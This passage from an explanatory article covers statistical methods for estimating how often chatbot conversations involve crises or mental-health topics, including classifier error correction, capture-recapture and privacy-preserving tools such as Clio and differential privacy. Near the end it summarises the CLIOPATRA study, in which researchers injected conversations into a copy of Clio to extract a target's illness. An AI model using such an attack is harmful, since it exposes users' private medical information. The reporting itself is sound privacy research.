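A classifier with 95% specificity would flag 5% of conversations even if none were about mental health. This one flagged slightly less than that, so the corrected share is negative. But the specificity is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a validation sample of about 39 relevant and 331 irrelevant conversations. With so few irrelevant conversations, the true specificity could plausibly be between 92% and 97%, which puts the corrected share between about −4% and 2%. Even a specificity of 95.4%, which rounds to 95%, would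 make the corrected share positive.

The negative figure does not show that nobody in the collection discussed mental health. It may not even be a fair correction of the 4.90%, because the readers who checked the classifier used a yes-or-no label for "mental health related", which did not exactly match the expansive definition. The classifier seems to have flagged about 51 of the 370 validation conversations (14%), too far above 4.90% to be explained by chance. Either the team tested a broader output than the one it used for the expansive count, or the 370 conversations were not typical of the full collection. The article does not specify which output the team compared with the readers' label.

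The readers' labels give an estimated share of about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 14%. If the 370 conversations were a random sample of the collection, this is already an unbiased estimate of the share of the whole collection that the readers would label this way. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) explains that human labels on a random sample give a valid prevalence without a classifier, and that adding a classifier narrows the interval.

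Researchers handle impossible results, such as negative estimates, in different ways. Epitools' *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, warns that a negative estimate is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, replaced negative estimates with zero. The model's specificity of 96.8% was estimated from only 94 pairs. Replacing a negative estimate with zero hides evidence that the error rates are wrong, so it is better to also publish the unaltered estimate and its interval.

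The correction also fails when a classifier flags nothing, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on customer-service agents. The study measured recall for patterns of failure but calculated the flagged share from single turns of conversation, and it warns against mixing these units. A company would mix units in the same way if it used recall measured on messages to correct a share of users.

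### Error rates from a test set

A classifier's error rates can change greatly from one set of messages to another, so rates borrowed from a published test may not hold for a company's own messages. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter built by Verily, a health technology company. They used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half were crises, including suicide, psychosis, abuse and eating disorders, and half were routine health messages about topics such as appointments and insurance. The filter's recall was 99.0% and its specificity 99.2%. On 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a public dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA, recall was 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%.

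The team then projected the filter's precision for different shares of crisis messages:

| Share of messages that are crises | Precision with Verily's messages | Precision with NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38% | 3% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 5% | 87% | 27% |

At a crisis share of 0.15%, the same calculation gives precision of about 16% and 1%. Even the better column is uncertain, because its specificity is estimated from only seven false alarms among 900 messages. At a crisis share of 0.5%, the 95% interval for its precision runs from 20% to 57%.

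A filter can have high precision and still miss most crises. A general moderation model from OpenAI caught only 42% of the crises in Verily's messages. Its specificity on those messages was 99.9%, so its projected precision was 68% if 0.5% of messages involved a crisis.

Specificity depends on what the irrelevant messages are about. A filter can distinguish a suicidal message more easily from an insurance query than from a novelist's draft or a question from a worried friend. In a general chatbot's logs, which are full of code and emails, the filter might have higher specificity than in either test. Verily's test of recall was also fairly easy, since 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly. The two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99, compared with 0.65 for the readers of real conversations in McBain and colleagues' study.

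### Checking what the classifier left out

Researchers can instead measure the classifier's errors on the logs themselves with two-phase sampling. It sorts every conversation, then people read a random sample of the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest.

Reviewing samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations makes it possible to correct the count without assuming the classifier's specificity. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged conversations and find that 60% are crises, which implies about 1,200 crises among all those flagged. They also read 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find three crises. Each represents about 100 unflagged conversations, so the classifier missed about 300 crises. The estimated total is about 1,500 crises, or 0.15% of all conversations, and the classifier's recall is about 80%.

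An estimate based on only three cases is imprecise. The 95% interval for missed crises runs from about 60 to 875, so recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. Even if none had been found in the 10,000, up to about 370 missed crises would still be plausible.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a formula for the lowest recall that is consistent with both samples:

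minimum recall = fewest plausible caught / (fewest plausible caught + most plausible missed)

The reviewers' sample of flags suggests that the classifier caught at least 1,126 crises, so the minimum detection rate is 1,126/(1,126 + 875), or 56%. A company that had to guarantee a detection rate to a regulator could promise only 56%, even though its best estimate was 80%.

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a similar design to count something almost as rare, Texas police crash reports mentioning that someone involved was pregnant. A keyword search flagged 6,840 of 5,018,079 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also read 499,306 of the unflagged reports to estimate how many the search had missed, and people checked a sample of the model's decisions. The corrected total was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

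The study used human checks to correct the model's errors within the flagged group, where about 78% of reports were relevant. A small error in specificity distorts the count much less there than it would across all five million reports, of which about 0.1% were relevant.

But Rafe and Das also estimated that the reports recorded at most 3.09% of the pregnant drivers expected to be in crashes in any year, because officers often had no reason to note a pregnancy. Correcting for classifier errors in chat logs likewise cannot recover a crisis that the user never mentioned.

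### Using the classifier's scores

Most classifiers can give each conversation a score as well as a yes or no, so reviewers can read a larger share of the unflagged conversations that came close to being flagged. Suppose 18,000 of the unflagged conversations have fairly high scores and contain 270 of the 300 missed crises, while the other 980,000 contain 30. Reviewers read 3,000 from the high-scoring group and 7,000 from the rest, then scale up the count from each group separately. The standard error for the number missed is about 75, compared with about 170 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need over 50,000 conversations to do as well.

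In a typical review, reviewers would find about 45 crises in the high-scoring group and none in the low-scoring group. That raises the lower limit for missed crises from about 60 to 200. The upper limit barely changes, because finding none in 7,000 low-scoring conversations is still compatible with about 500 missed crises in that group. To rule out a large number of well-hidden crises, reviewers have to read many conversations that look harmless.

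*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends sampling by classifier score to estimate the accuracy figures that EU law requires from social media platforms. Inaccurate scores make the method less efficient but do not bias the estimate, because reviewers read a random sample from each score group.

Pinterest takes the idea further by giving every item its own chance of selection, based on its score and its number of views. The estimate then weights each item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 1 in 500 chance counts 100 times as much as one with a 1 in 5 chance. Dobi and colleagues report that this sampling method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample for the same number of labels. In their simulations, the estimates stayed accurate when the scores got much worse, but the intervals widened by 63%.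 Relying too heavily on the scores also made the estimates worse, because a few violations with low scores then had very large weights.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach starts from the classifier's result for the whole log and subtracts its average error in a random sample that people have labelled. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for machine-learning predictions of many kinds, and note that survey statisticians already used the same calculation for averages. For prevalence, it is

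estimate = flagged share of log − (flagged share of sample − human-labelled share of sample)

Suppose the classifier flags 0.20% of the log. People then read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and judge that 18 are crises. The classifier flagged 24 of the same 10,000. The human labels alone would give 0.18%. The corrected estimate is 0.20% − (0.24% − 0.18%), or 0.14%. This calculation allows for the sample containing, by chance, 24 flagged conversations instead of the expected 20.

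It adjusts slightly too much, though, because only about 60% of flags are right. A tuned version counts each of the four extra flags as 0.6 of a crisis, which gives 0.16%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples even the untuned version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table compares the methods for the log of 1,000,000 conversations. The Rogan–Gladen error rates come from the same random sample.

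| Method | Conversations people read | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10,000 | 0.039 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 10,000 | 0.040 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10,000 | 0.033 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 10,000 | 0.028 |
| Two-phase sampling, without scores | 10,500 | 0.018 |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is no better than ignoring the classifier. Two-phase sampling does best because its reviewers read 500 flagged conversations, while a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 20.

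Lee and colleagues emphasise that the Rogan–Gladen correction has the advantage of remaining valid when crises are more common in the labelled set than in the log, as long as the classifier's recall and specificity are the same in both. A team could therefore measure recall on a collection of known crises instead of searching thousands of ordinary conversations for them. But if the crises in the collection are mostly explicit, the team will overestimate recall and the corrected prevalence will be too low.

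### What classifiers and reviewers both miss

All these methods rely on the human labels being correct. When people describe a crisis indirectly, both the classifier and the reviewer may miss it. Nelson and colleagues' dataset includes "relief lines" for self-harm scars and "13'ing" for suicide, and a reviewer who doesn't know these terms could easily overlook them.

Detection also varies by type of crisis. OpenAI's moderation model caught 67.5% of the suicide messages in that dataset but only 20.8% of those about psychosis, which it was not designed to detect. A single recall figure for "crisis" would hide this difference and change with the mix of crises in the data.

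Fiction can cause both misses and false alarms. Human reviewers do no better than a classifier when nothing in the text shows whether a character's plans are the user's own.

Some crises are visible only across several conversations. A user might ask how to write a will on Monday, look for a new home for the dog on Wednesday and ask about painkillers on Friday. A reviewer who saw only one of these would reasonably call it harmless, so even a perfect review of single conversations would leave this person out of the count. To find such cases, a company would have to sample users and let reviewers read everything each one wrote over a period, which intrudes much more on privacy.

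Other languages are easy to neglect because each may be a small part of the log. If 5% of conversations are in Portuguese, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations contains about 500 of them. If 0.15% of those involve a crisis because the classifier missed every Portuguese case, reviewers would still have a nearly 50% chance of finding none in the sample. Overall recall would still look acceptable. To measure how well it detects crises in Portuguese, a company needs a separate, larger sample and reviewers who speak the language.

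Disagreements between reviewers about unflagged conversations can change the estimate a lot. In the earlier example, each of the three crises that reviewers found among those conversations stood for about 100 others, so if one was a mistake, the number missed would fall from 300 to 200. At least two more people should therefore read every crisis found in this group. Dobi and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three human reviewers had recall about three percentage points higher than a single reviewer's, with fewer false alarms.

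Reviewers who read thousands of harmless conversations may also lose attention and miss a real crisis. A company can test for this by mixing known crises into the conversations under review and recording how many the reviewers notice. Comparing several detectors can reveal further misses, but not crises that none of them can detect.

### When a trend is a classifier update

Suppose the true share stays at 0.15%, but the company replaces its classifier, raising recall from 80% to 90% and lowering specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%. The flagged share rises from 0.22% to 0.33%. The published figures would show crisis conversations increasing by half, although only about 13% of the increase comes from catching more real crises and the rest comes from more false positives.

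Changes of this size are plausible, since a company may switch to a newer language model or reword its instructions. In one of Dobi and colleagues' tests, recall varied by 18 percentage points between models that labelled the same content. They note that for rare content, labelling errors mostly raise the measured share. Before Pinterest accepts that a sudden increase is real, it therefore labels the same sample again and sends the items that most influence the result to experts.

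A company can tell whether a change in the measured rate comes from a classifier update or a real change in use by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations. If the new one flags 0.33% of last month's conversations and the old one flagged 0.22%, the break in the series comes from the update. The company should then relabel earlier months with the new classifier, if it still has the data, or publish both series for an overlapping period. It also needs human checks of both classifiers, because comparing their flags doesn't show which is more accurate.

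Comparisons between chatbots can mislead in the same way, even with a single classifier. Suppose two services both have a true crisis share of 0.15%, but one has more users who write fiction, so the classifier's specificity is 99.8% on that service and 99.9% on the other. If a regulator corrects both figures using a specificity of 99.9%, the service with more fiction appears to have a crisis share of 0.27%, nearly twice its true share.

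Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this when a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the more accurate model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether the same correction can be used for both.

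Keeping the classifier unchanged does not solve the problem either, because the way people write can change. Suppose it catches 95% of explicit statements and 40% of indirect ones. If 73% of crises are stated explicitly, its recall is 80%. Users who expect a list of hotlines whenever they mention suicide may start to write more indirectly. If only half of crises are then stated explicitly, recall falls to about 68%. The measured share would decline even if the number of people in crisis stayed the same, and a correction that still assumed 80% recall would not remove this false decline.

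## Estimating what every detector missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two detectors to estimate how many crises both missed. People read only the conversations that at least one detector flagged, which saves them the considerable work of searching unflagged conversations for missed crises.

The method comes from counting animals. As Webster and Kemp (2012) recount in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, and Lincoln did so independently in 1930 for waterfowl. Suppose a biologist catches 200 fish, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 100 includes 20 marked fish. Since a fifth of the second catch has marks, the 200 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, which makes 1,000 fish. If two lists contain *A* and *B* entries, and *M* entries are on both,

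total = *A* × *B* / *M*

### Two lists of conversations

Suppose a company's reviewers confirm 600 crisis conversations that a classifier flagged and 400 from a second source, with 240 on both lists. The classifier caught 240 of the second source's 400, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all crisis conversations, the total is 600/0.6, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 760 different conversations, so about 240 are on neither list.

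The second source could be a classifier that another team built independently, or reports from users. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) similarly used two major lists of reported phishing sites to estimate how many such sites existed. But Dobi and colleagues point out that users underreport many harms, don't always report content they went looking for, and send too few reports about rare problems. In a private chat, usually only the person in crisis could make the report. If the company had 40 confirmed reports instead of 400, with 24 on the classifier's list, the estimate would still be 1,000, but its standard error would rise from about 30 conversations to about 120.

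When the overlap is small, the simple formula is unstable, and it fails completely if the lists share nothing. Chapman's version, which *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses to estimate unreported infections, avoids dividing by zero:

total = (*A* + 1)(*B* + 1) / (*M* + 1) − 1

For lists of 600 and 400, it gives 999. For lists of six and four with two in common, it gives 10.7 instead of 12. Webster and Kemp found substantial errors in some published applications of both formulas.

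### Whether chat logs meet the assumptions

The method requires a closed population, which nothing enters or leaves between the two searches. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* met this requirement because everyone in its population had already died. A company can nearly meet it by running both detectors on one frozen copy of a week's logs. Searching live logs at different times is riskier. Suppose there are 1,000 crises, the first detector flags 600, and a hotline message then prompts half of those 600 users to delete the conversation. If the second detector finds 40% of the remaining 700, it will list 280 conversations, 120 of them already on the first list, and the estimate will be 1,400.

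The company also has to recognise when two entries are the same conversation. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) says the standard formula suits lists that share an error-free identifier. The company can match entries from two classifiers run on the same logs by conversation ID, but a user report may contain only a screenshot. If reviewers failed to match a tenth of the 240 shared conversations, the estimate would rise to 1,111.

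False positives also inflate the estimate. Suppose the company used all 1,000 of the classifier's raw flags, 400 of which were wrong, and none of the wrong ones appeared in the second list. Its estimate would be 1,000 × 400/240, or 1,667. Reviewers therefore need to confirm the entries on both lists, using the same definition.

The two sources must also be independent, meaning that a conversation's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Sources can look separate without being independent. If the second list came from a team that reads only what the classifier flags, for example, all 400 of its cases would also be on the classifier's list. The formula would then give a total of 600, as if the classifier had missed nothing.

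Finally, the method assumes that every conversation has the same chance of being caught. (It is enough for this to be true of one list, such as a random sample.) Chat logs violate this assumption, since "I want to kill myself" is much easier to detect than a question about tall bridges.

### When both detectors miss the same cases

Suppose there are 1,000 crisis conversations, half explicit and half disguised. Two detectors each find 90% of the explicit ones and 10% of the disguised ones, and their errors are independent within each half.

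| | Explicit | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| On each list | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| On both lists | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| On neither list | 5 | 405 | 410 |

The estimate is 500 × 500/410, or about 610. The lists contain 590 different conversations, so the company would conclude that it had missed about 20 when it had missed 410. The 95% interval, about 599 to 620, is narrow but excludes the true total of 1,000.

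The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the company builds the second detector to catch what the first one misses, so that it finds 90% of disguised crises and 10% of explicit ones. Each list still has 500 conversations, but only 90 are on both, and the estimate is almost 2,800. This pair of detectors would miss far fewer people in danger, but its estimate of how many there are would be much less accurate.

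Language models share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

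Better models may not help, because more accurate models can make more similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. That percentage doesn't apply to crisis detection, where a yes-or-no label has only one wrong answer, but Kohli's measure, the average correlation between two models' errors, roughly does. It was 0.39 on the set with the 51 shared failures. If two crisis classifiers each found 60% of 1,000 crises and their errors were correlated at 0.39, they would share about 454 conversations instead of 360, and the estimate would be about 790. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for crisis conversations, but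 an estimate from two language models is best read as a lower bound.

### Splitting the lists and adding a third

One remedy is to stratify by making a separate estimate for each kind of conversation. If reviewers sorted the confirmed cases in the example into explicit and disguised, the formula would give 450 × 450/405 for the first group and 50 × 50/5 for the second. Each comes to 500, so the total is right. But the second estimate depends on only five shared conversations. With three it would have been 833, and with eight, 313. The study of homeless deaths made separate estimates where its two sources differed in features such as age or region. For chat logs, language and topic are obvious choices, but reviewers can stratify only by differences they notice.

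With two lists there is no way to tell from the data whether the sources are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three, though it found only one study that had used them. Researchers usually analyse three or more lists with a log-linear model. It predicts the logarithm of the number of cases in each combination of lists by adding a term for each list and a term for each pair of lists that tend to catch the same cases. With three lists and all three pair terms, the estimate is

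missed = (*A* only × *B* only × *C* only × all three) / (*A* and *B* only × *A* and *C* only × *B* and *C* only)

Adding a third detector with the same detection rates to the example would bring the estimate to exactly 1,000, the correct total, but this is a coincidence of the round numbers used. If each detector found 5% of disguised crises instead of 10%, the estimate would be about 555 with two detectors and about 670 with three, which is still a third too low.

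The formula assumes that the link between any two lists is the same whether or not the third list includes the case. No amount of data can test this, because the test would require knowing how many cases all three lists missed. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, 2021) show that models can fit the observed lists equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. They argue that researchers who can't justify such an assumption for their data should not publish an estimate at all.

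### Chao's lower bound

Chao's estimator accepts that some cases are harder to catch and aims only for a minimum. If the lists together contain *n* cases, with *f*₁ cases on exactly one list and *f*₂ on exactly two, then

total ≥ *n* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If many cases turned up only once, the detectors probably missed many others. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* describes how the estimator has been useful for whooping cough, where milder cases are less likely to be recorded.

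*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimator to text classifiers. Five classifiers took turns suggesting documents that might be relevant to a research review, and a simulated reviewer accepted or rejected each one. In an example with 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant, the system had found 92 of the relevant ones after 500 decisions. Of these, 40 had been found by only one classifier and 33 by exactly two. The estimated total was 92 + 40²/(2 × 33), or about 116, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145. This is close to the true total of 120, but almost 5% of the documents were relevant, about 30 times the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

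The bound can still be far below the true number when there are cases that no detector can find. Suppose five detectors search for 1,000 crises. Each finds 90% of the 500 explicit ones and 10% of 250 disguised ones, and none can recognise the remaining 250. Together they will find about 600, and Chao's formula will give about 750. That estimate accounts for the disguised conversations the detectors happened to miss, but leaves out the 250 they could never have found. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) likewise cautions that its own use of the estimator covers only what its chosen sampling methods could reach.

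### Varying the assumed dependence

Instead of assuming independence, a researcher can calculate the total for a range of assumptions. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, developed a method for doing this, which they used to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. For two lists, it relies on the relationship

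missed = odds ratio × *A* only × *B* only / both

The odds ratio is the odds that the second source finds a case the first one found, divided by the odds that it finds a case the first one missed. It is 1 if the sources are independent. For the lists of 600 and 400, an odds ratio of 0.5 gives a total of 880, 1 gives 1,000, and 3 gives 1,480. A company could publish that range and explain why it chose those limits.

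The hardest step is choosing the limits. In the example with explicit and disguised crises, the true odds ratio is about 21. A researcher who considered only values up to 3 would report a maximum of about 650, far below the true 1,000.

### Counting people with opioid use disorder

Public health researchers have used capture-recapture for years to estimate how many people have drug problems, and the results can depend heavily on choices made before the calculation. *A comparative analysis of methodological practices used in capture–recapture population size estimation* (Bradley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight combinations of methods, using linked ambulance, hospital, prescription and death records for New York State adults under 65 in 2020. The estimated share with opioid use disorder ranged from 4.6% to 9.9%, a difference of nearly 650,000 people.

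The estimate depended most on how a case was defined. A single overdose could qualify someone under the looser definition, while the stricter one generally required a second incident or more direct evidence of the disorder. In one comparison, the looser definition added 7% to the number of people in the records but raised the estimated total by 82%, from 5.4% of adults to 9.9%. The extra people were presumably less likely to appear on several lists, so the model produced a much larger estimate of the hidden population. About 89% of the people in the higher estimate appeared in none of the records. A company that included a few borderline conversations in its lists could inflate its estimate in the same way.

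Bradley and colleagues also tested the effect of removing referrals, in which an ambulance takes someone to hospital and one overdose produces two records. These duplicates increase the overlap between lists, so they would make a simple two-list estimate too low. Removing them nevertheless lowered the estimate in three of four comparisons, though no difference was statistically clear. With several lists and many possible models, even the direction of a bias can be hard to predict. The team recommends removing referrals where possible and being wary of death records, because someone who has died can't appear on a later list. It preferred an estimate of 4.2% of all adults, or about 648,000 people.

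Other researchers doubt that capture-recapture is the best way to estimate missed cases. *Estimating the prevalence of problem drug use from drug-related mortality data* proposes using linked treatment and death records instead, and calls this "potentially more justifiable" than the UK's annual capture-recapture estimates. Chat logs have some advantages over health records, such as exact identifiers and a population that a company can hold fixed. But hospitals and pharmacies encounter people for different reasons, whereas two classifiers read the same text and so may miss the same cases.

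### Distress that nobody typed

No detector can flag a crisis that left no trace in the text. If 1,000 people used a service while in crisis and 300 of them never mentioned it, a perfect capture-recapture estimate would be 700. Adding more detectors would only narrow the interval around 700.

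## Analysing logs without exposing users

Counting crises in chat logs involves processing some of the most private things people write. A company can make this less intrusive by having software read the chats and releasing only totals, but totals can expose people too. If a company reports one suicidal user in a village of 100 people, the neighbours may guess who it is. Companies can protect users by leaving small groups out of the results or adding random noise to the totals, but these methods are most likely to hide rare uses.

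### How Clio works

Clio, the tool that Anthropic used in its study of emotional conversations, is now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. It writes at most two sentences, in English, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
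2. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups answers with similar numbers into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 answers from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description.
5. An auditor model grades each description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score below 3.

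Analysts see only the titles, descriptions and counts.

To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set about 18 troubling subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. The team thinks accuracy was lower partly because the model tended to avoid such material. The topics in the first set averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the 94% is weak evidence of how well Clio handles a topic that makes up 0.15% of a log.

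People also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations that covered several topics, where the summary left some topics out.

To test privacy, the team ran the auditor on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. But Clio's last filter uses the same kind of model as the auditor, so both could miss the same private detail.

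### What a minimum cluster size removes

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. Suppose an analyst runs it on 1,000,000 conversations, each from a different user, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) show signs of suicidal intent. If 1% of the conversations are in Catalan and the rate is the same, 15 of the 10,000 Catalan conversations show these signs. If Clio drops any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, it would drop a cluster containing only those 15.

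Because Clio writes its summaries in English, the Catalan cases could join a large cluster with cases in other languages. But if the analyst asks for a breakdown by language, Clio will withhold the Catalan figure, since 15 cases is below the minimum. If the analyst runs Clio on the Catalan conversations alone, the topic will disappear or merge into a vaguer one, such as "discuss personal difficulties". Readers would not learn that anyone had written about suicide in Catalan. To reach 50 cases, the sample would need about 33,000 Catalan conversations.

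Open-ended clustering can miss cases in large languages too. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, but Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If someone asks about redundancy pay and then says they want to die, the conversation may end up in a cluster about employment law. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The clustering instructions also favour titles that describe harm clearly, so a title can sound more alarming than most conversations in its cluster.

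Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for estimating prevalence, such as those in its study of emotional conversations. An analyst could have a model answer "Does the user say that they intend or plan to end their own life?" for every conversation, then count the yes answers. If the model labels the conversations correctly, the count includes all 1,500 cases, whatever else the users discussed. The Catalan figure is still below 50, but the company can publish it as "fewer than 50 of 10,000", which puts the share below 0.5%. It can also combine small languages, since ten like Catalan would have 150 cases between them.

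Withholding a small number does not always hide it. If the company publishes the total of 1,500 and the figure for every other language, anyone can subtract to find the withheld figure of 15 for Catalan. Anthropic acknowledges that this can happen, but treats it as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

### Adding noise to the count

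Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that protects people even when readers can compare or subtract published figures. Suppose a company reports 1,500 users in crisis, one person deletes their account, and the company then reports 1,499. Anyone who knows who left can work out that this person was in crisis. To prevent this, the guarantee requires every possible result to be almost as likely without a person's data as with it:

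probability of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same limit must hold with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. At epsilon 1, including someone's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. If a neighbour thought there was a 1% chance that someone was among the 1,500, the published figure could raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%.

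A company that holds the logs can count the cases exactly and add one random number before publishing. It usually draws this number from a Laplace distribution, which has a standard deviation of √2/ε when one person can change the count by at most one. At ε = 1, the noise typically shifts the count by one or two, and by no more than three about 95% of the time. The company might publish 1,501 instead of 1,500, and the share would still be 0.15%. False alarms would distort the count far more, even with a very accurate classifier.

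The noise is just as small for the Catalan users, so their count of 15 would usually be published as a number between 12 and 18. A minimum of 50 would have removed this count. Publishing a noisy count for each language doesn't weaken the overall privacy guarantee, as long as the company counts each user under only one language.

The company must add more noise if one person can change the count by more. If it counts conversations and allows up to 20 per user, the standard deviation of the noise is 20 times as large. Repeated reports also weaken the privacy guarantee. Someone who used the service every week could appear in 52 weekly counts. If each count had an epsilon of 1, their total for the year would be 52, which is practically no protection. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would raise the standard deviation of the noise in each weekly count to about 74, or 5% of the 1,500 cases.

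Noise added centrally does not protect users from the company itself, which still sees the exact data. For that, each user's device would have to label the conversations and randomize the answer before sending it. This is Warner's spinner in software. At epsilon 1, the device sends the true answer with probability

*p* = e/(1 + e) ≈ 73%

and the opposite answer otherwise. (Warner's design with *p* at 0.75 has an epsilon of about 1.1.)

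From 1,000,000 users, the company would receive about 270,000 yeses, only about 1,100 of them from the 1,500 people in crisis. It can still estimate the number of cases, but the standard error is

√(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1) = √(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) / 0.462 ≈ 960

The 95% interval for the 1,500 cases would run from below zero to about 3,400. The table shows how the error changes with epsilon.

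| Epsilon | Error in the count, noise added centrally | Error in the count, noise added on each device |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 960 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 235 |

Device-level noise becomes practical at a very large scale, because the number of cases grows faster than the error. With a billion users and 1.5 million cases, the standard error at epsilon 1 would be about 30,000, or 2% of the cases. If 1% of those users wrote in Catalan, the error would be about 20% of the cases among them. Adding noise on each device makes most sense if the company can't read the messages, as OpenAI plans for ChatGPT. It protects users much less if the company stores the conversations in readable form.

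### Private versions of Clio and an attack on the original

Adding noise to a number is simple, but Clio also publishes text descriptions, and Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to give a formal privacy guarantee for descriptions this rich. *Urania* (2025) offers a way to do it. A language model picks out keywords from each conversation, and a differentially private algorithm groups the conversations. The system then uses noisy counts to decide which keywords it can release for each group, and a model writes a description from those keywords.

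*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to study image-generation conversations. It points out that Urania's privacy guarantee holds even if the model fails to remove someone's name, and reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those made without the guarantee. *SHIP* (2026) introduces a newer private method and compares it with Urania, which it describes as a differentially private version of Clio.

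These systems can lose rare topics too. If only one person used a keyword, releasing it could expose them, so the system releases only keywords whose noisy count passes a threshold. At epsilon 1, with a one-in-a-million allowed chance that the privacy guarantee fails, a standard method sets the threshold at about 14 users. A keyword shared by all 15 Catalan cases would usually pass, but three keywords with five cases each usually would not. Real thresholds would be higher because the system has to divide epsilon among many keywords.

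Clio has no such guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker can exploit this to extract private medical information. They tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with public ones. The attacker could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack recovered the target's illness in up to 65% of cases, and when it extracted an illness, it was almost never wrong. Models used to check for privacy leaks missed major ones. The attack succeeded less often when Clio was processing more conversations.

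Anthropic told the researchers that it recognises the general risk but questions whether the attack is feasible, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations or what question it was meant to answer. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know, and that Anthropic's safeguards offer no formal protection. Nobody has demonstrated the attack on the live system. Still, estimating crisis use doesn't require written descriptions. A yes-or-no count with noise added centrally gives this kind of attack no text to exploit and is better suited to measuring prevalence.

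### What outside researchers could check

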